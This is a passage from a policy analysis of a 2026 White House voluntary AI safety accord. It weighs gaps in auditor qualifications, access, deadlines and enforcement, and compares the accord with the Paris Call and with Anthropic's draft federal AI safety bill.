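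She is still right that the accord lacks these definitions, as anyone can see. The commercial interest matters more in judging the remedy. Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a firm can audit a company's management of AI, not that it can tell whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A strict accreditation rule could favour firms like Schellman over research groups like METR, whose staff have done some of the most thorough reviews so far. Desai partly concedes this when she writes that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, while assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

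A second auditor's commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), argues that rules would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. This argument is also self-interested but plausible, given what underpaid pollution auditors did in Gujarat.

The accord doesn't specify the auditor's access either. A company could decline to show its auditor the model weights, the training records or the staff who disagreed with a release, and still keep its promise. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the government. Desai imagines an evaluator who finds a serious security flaw while the developer disputes the finding or tries to narrow the scope. Under the accord, the evaluator could take the dispute to the board but would have no guaranteed way to take it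 further.

Even a well-qualified auditor with good access might report too late to be useful. The companies have a date for hiring an auditor but none for finishing the audit. An audit that began in January 2027 and ended in December would cover models the company had probably replaced by then. The accord also sets no penalty for a company that hires no auditor or ignores its auditor's findings.

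### Whether a moral promise can bind a company

Supporters of the accord can point to how public it was. Six well-known executives signed in their own names, and Trump stressed that "the biggest people in the world signed that", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. A company that openly broke the promise would embarrass its chief executive and annoy a president who can harm its business. Customers and employees might also notice.

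Reputation can do this only if people find out about the breach, and they could fairly easily find out that a company had hired no auditor. The six companies are all named and have the same deadline, unlike the employers under New York City's hiring-tool law. Reporters will ask each of them in January. A company could refuse to answer, because its promise to hire an auditor doesn't require it to name one, but a refusal would look bad if the other five had answered.

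People outside the company are much less likely to learn that an auditor spent only three days reading policies. Without a published report, they can't tell a shallow audit from a thorough one, so a company gets no extra credit for paying for the thorough one. Reputational pressure should therefore be fairly good at getting companies to hire auditors but poor at making the auditors' work rigorous.

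Critics doubt that the accord will achieve even that much. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. He quotes Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who told NPR that the only way to reduce AI's harms is through "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" between developers. Pascal reasons that the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. If a company can gain billions by releasing a model a month before its rivals, some bad press about its auditor would do little to deter it.

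"Only" seems too strong, because developers have fixed faults that government testers found in voluntary tests. But Pascal is surely right about a company that doesn't want to know about its faults.

The courts may also supply some of the pressure that the accord lacks. Plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face incident allege that OpenAI broke a California computer fraud law. If an auditor had warned a company that its controls were failing, and the company had done nothing before a similar incident, plaintiffs would want the warning as evidence. That gives companies a reason to fix what their auditors find, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to keep audits narrow, which the accord doesn't prevent.

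The threat of regulation could also put pressure on the companies. In the accord, they accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Such a threat can make self-regulation work, but only if companies believe it. Trump opposes federal legislation on the subject, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus in Congress "elusive". Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord only a start.

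The task force has kept up some pressure since then. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". By December, the promise, which originally had no dates, included several. This is modest evidence that officials can get more out of a voluntary pledge by continuing to ask. They could next ask each company for its auditor's name, the scope of the work, and a list of what the auditor could not see. These disclosures would help outsiders distinguish a three-day audit from a three-month one without revealing trade secrets.

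### The Paris Call and Anthropic's own terms

On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed another voluntary text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common limits on risk. The Paris Call goes further on incident alerts, but the White House accord is firmer on outside assessment, because a company that has promised to hire an auditor by December 31 can't refuse on the grounds that an audit would be inappropriate.

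OpenAI and Anthropic signed both texts. Google and Meta signed only the American one. Microsoft signed only the French one, so its absence in September probably doesn't mean it objects to outside testing in general. The overlap also shows that voluntary pledges are limited, because a company can pick the one whose terms suit it.

Anthropic's own policy on independent evaluators and Amodei's September proposal cover several matters that the accord leaves open, including financial ties, access and publication. If the other five companies wrote these terms into their contracts, the accord would produce much better audits. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and can rewrite its policy.

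A federal law would be harder to rewrite, and Anthropic has drafted one. On October 16, Politico published the confidential draft, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026). In June, Anthropic had suggested that governments explore licensing them. It may have decided that a licensing scheme would take too long, but the draft would leave the gap that Desai complains about.

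The draft would also make it hard for the government to act on a bad evaluation. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If an evaluator found that 900 people could copy a model's weights, that would be a serious weakness, but hardly an imminent catastrophe. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

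It would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. The rewrite matters for auditing because Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A federal law that displaced that duty without an equally strong replacement would leave developers with fewer obligations than under current law.
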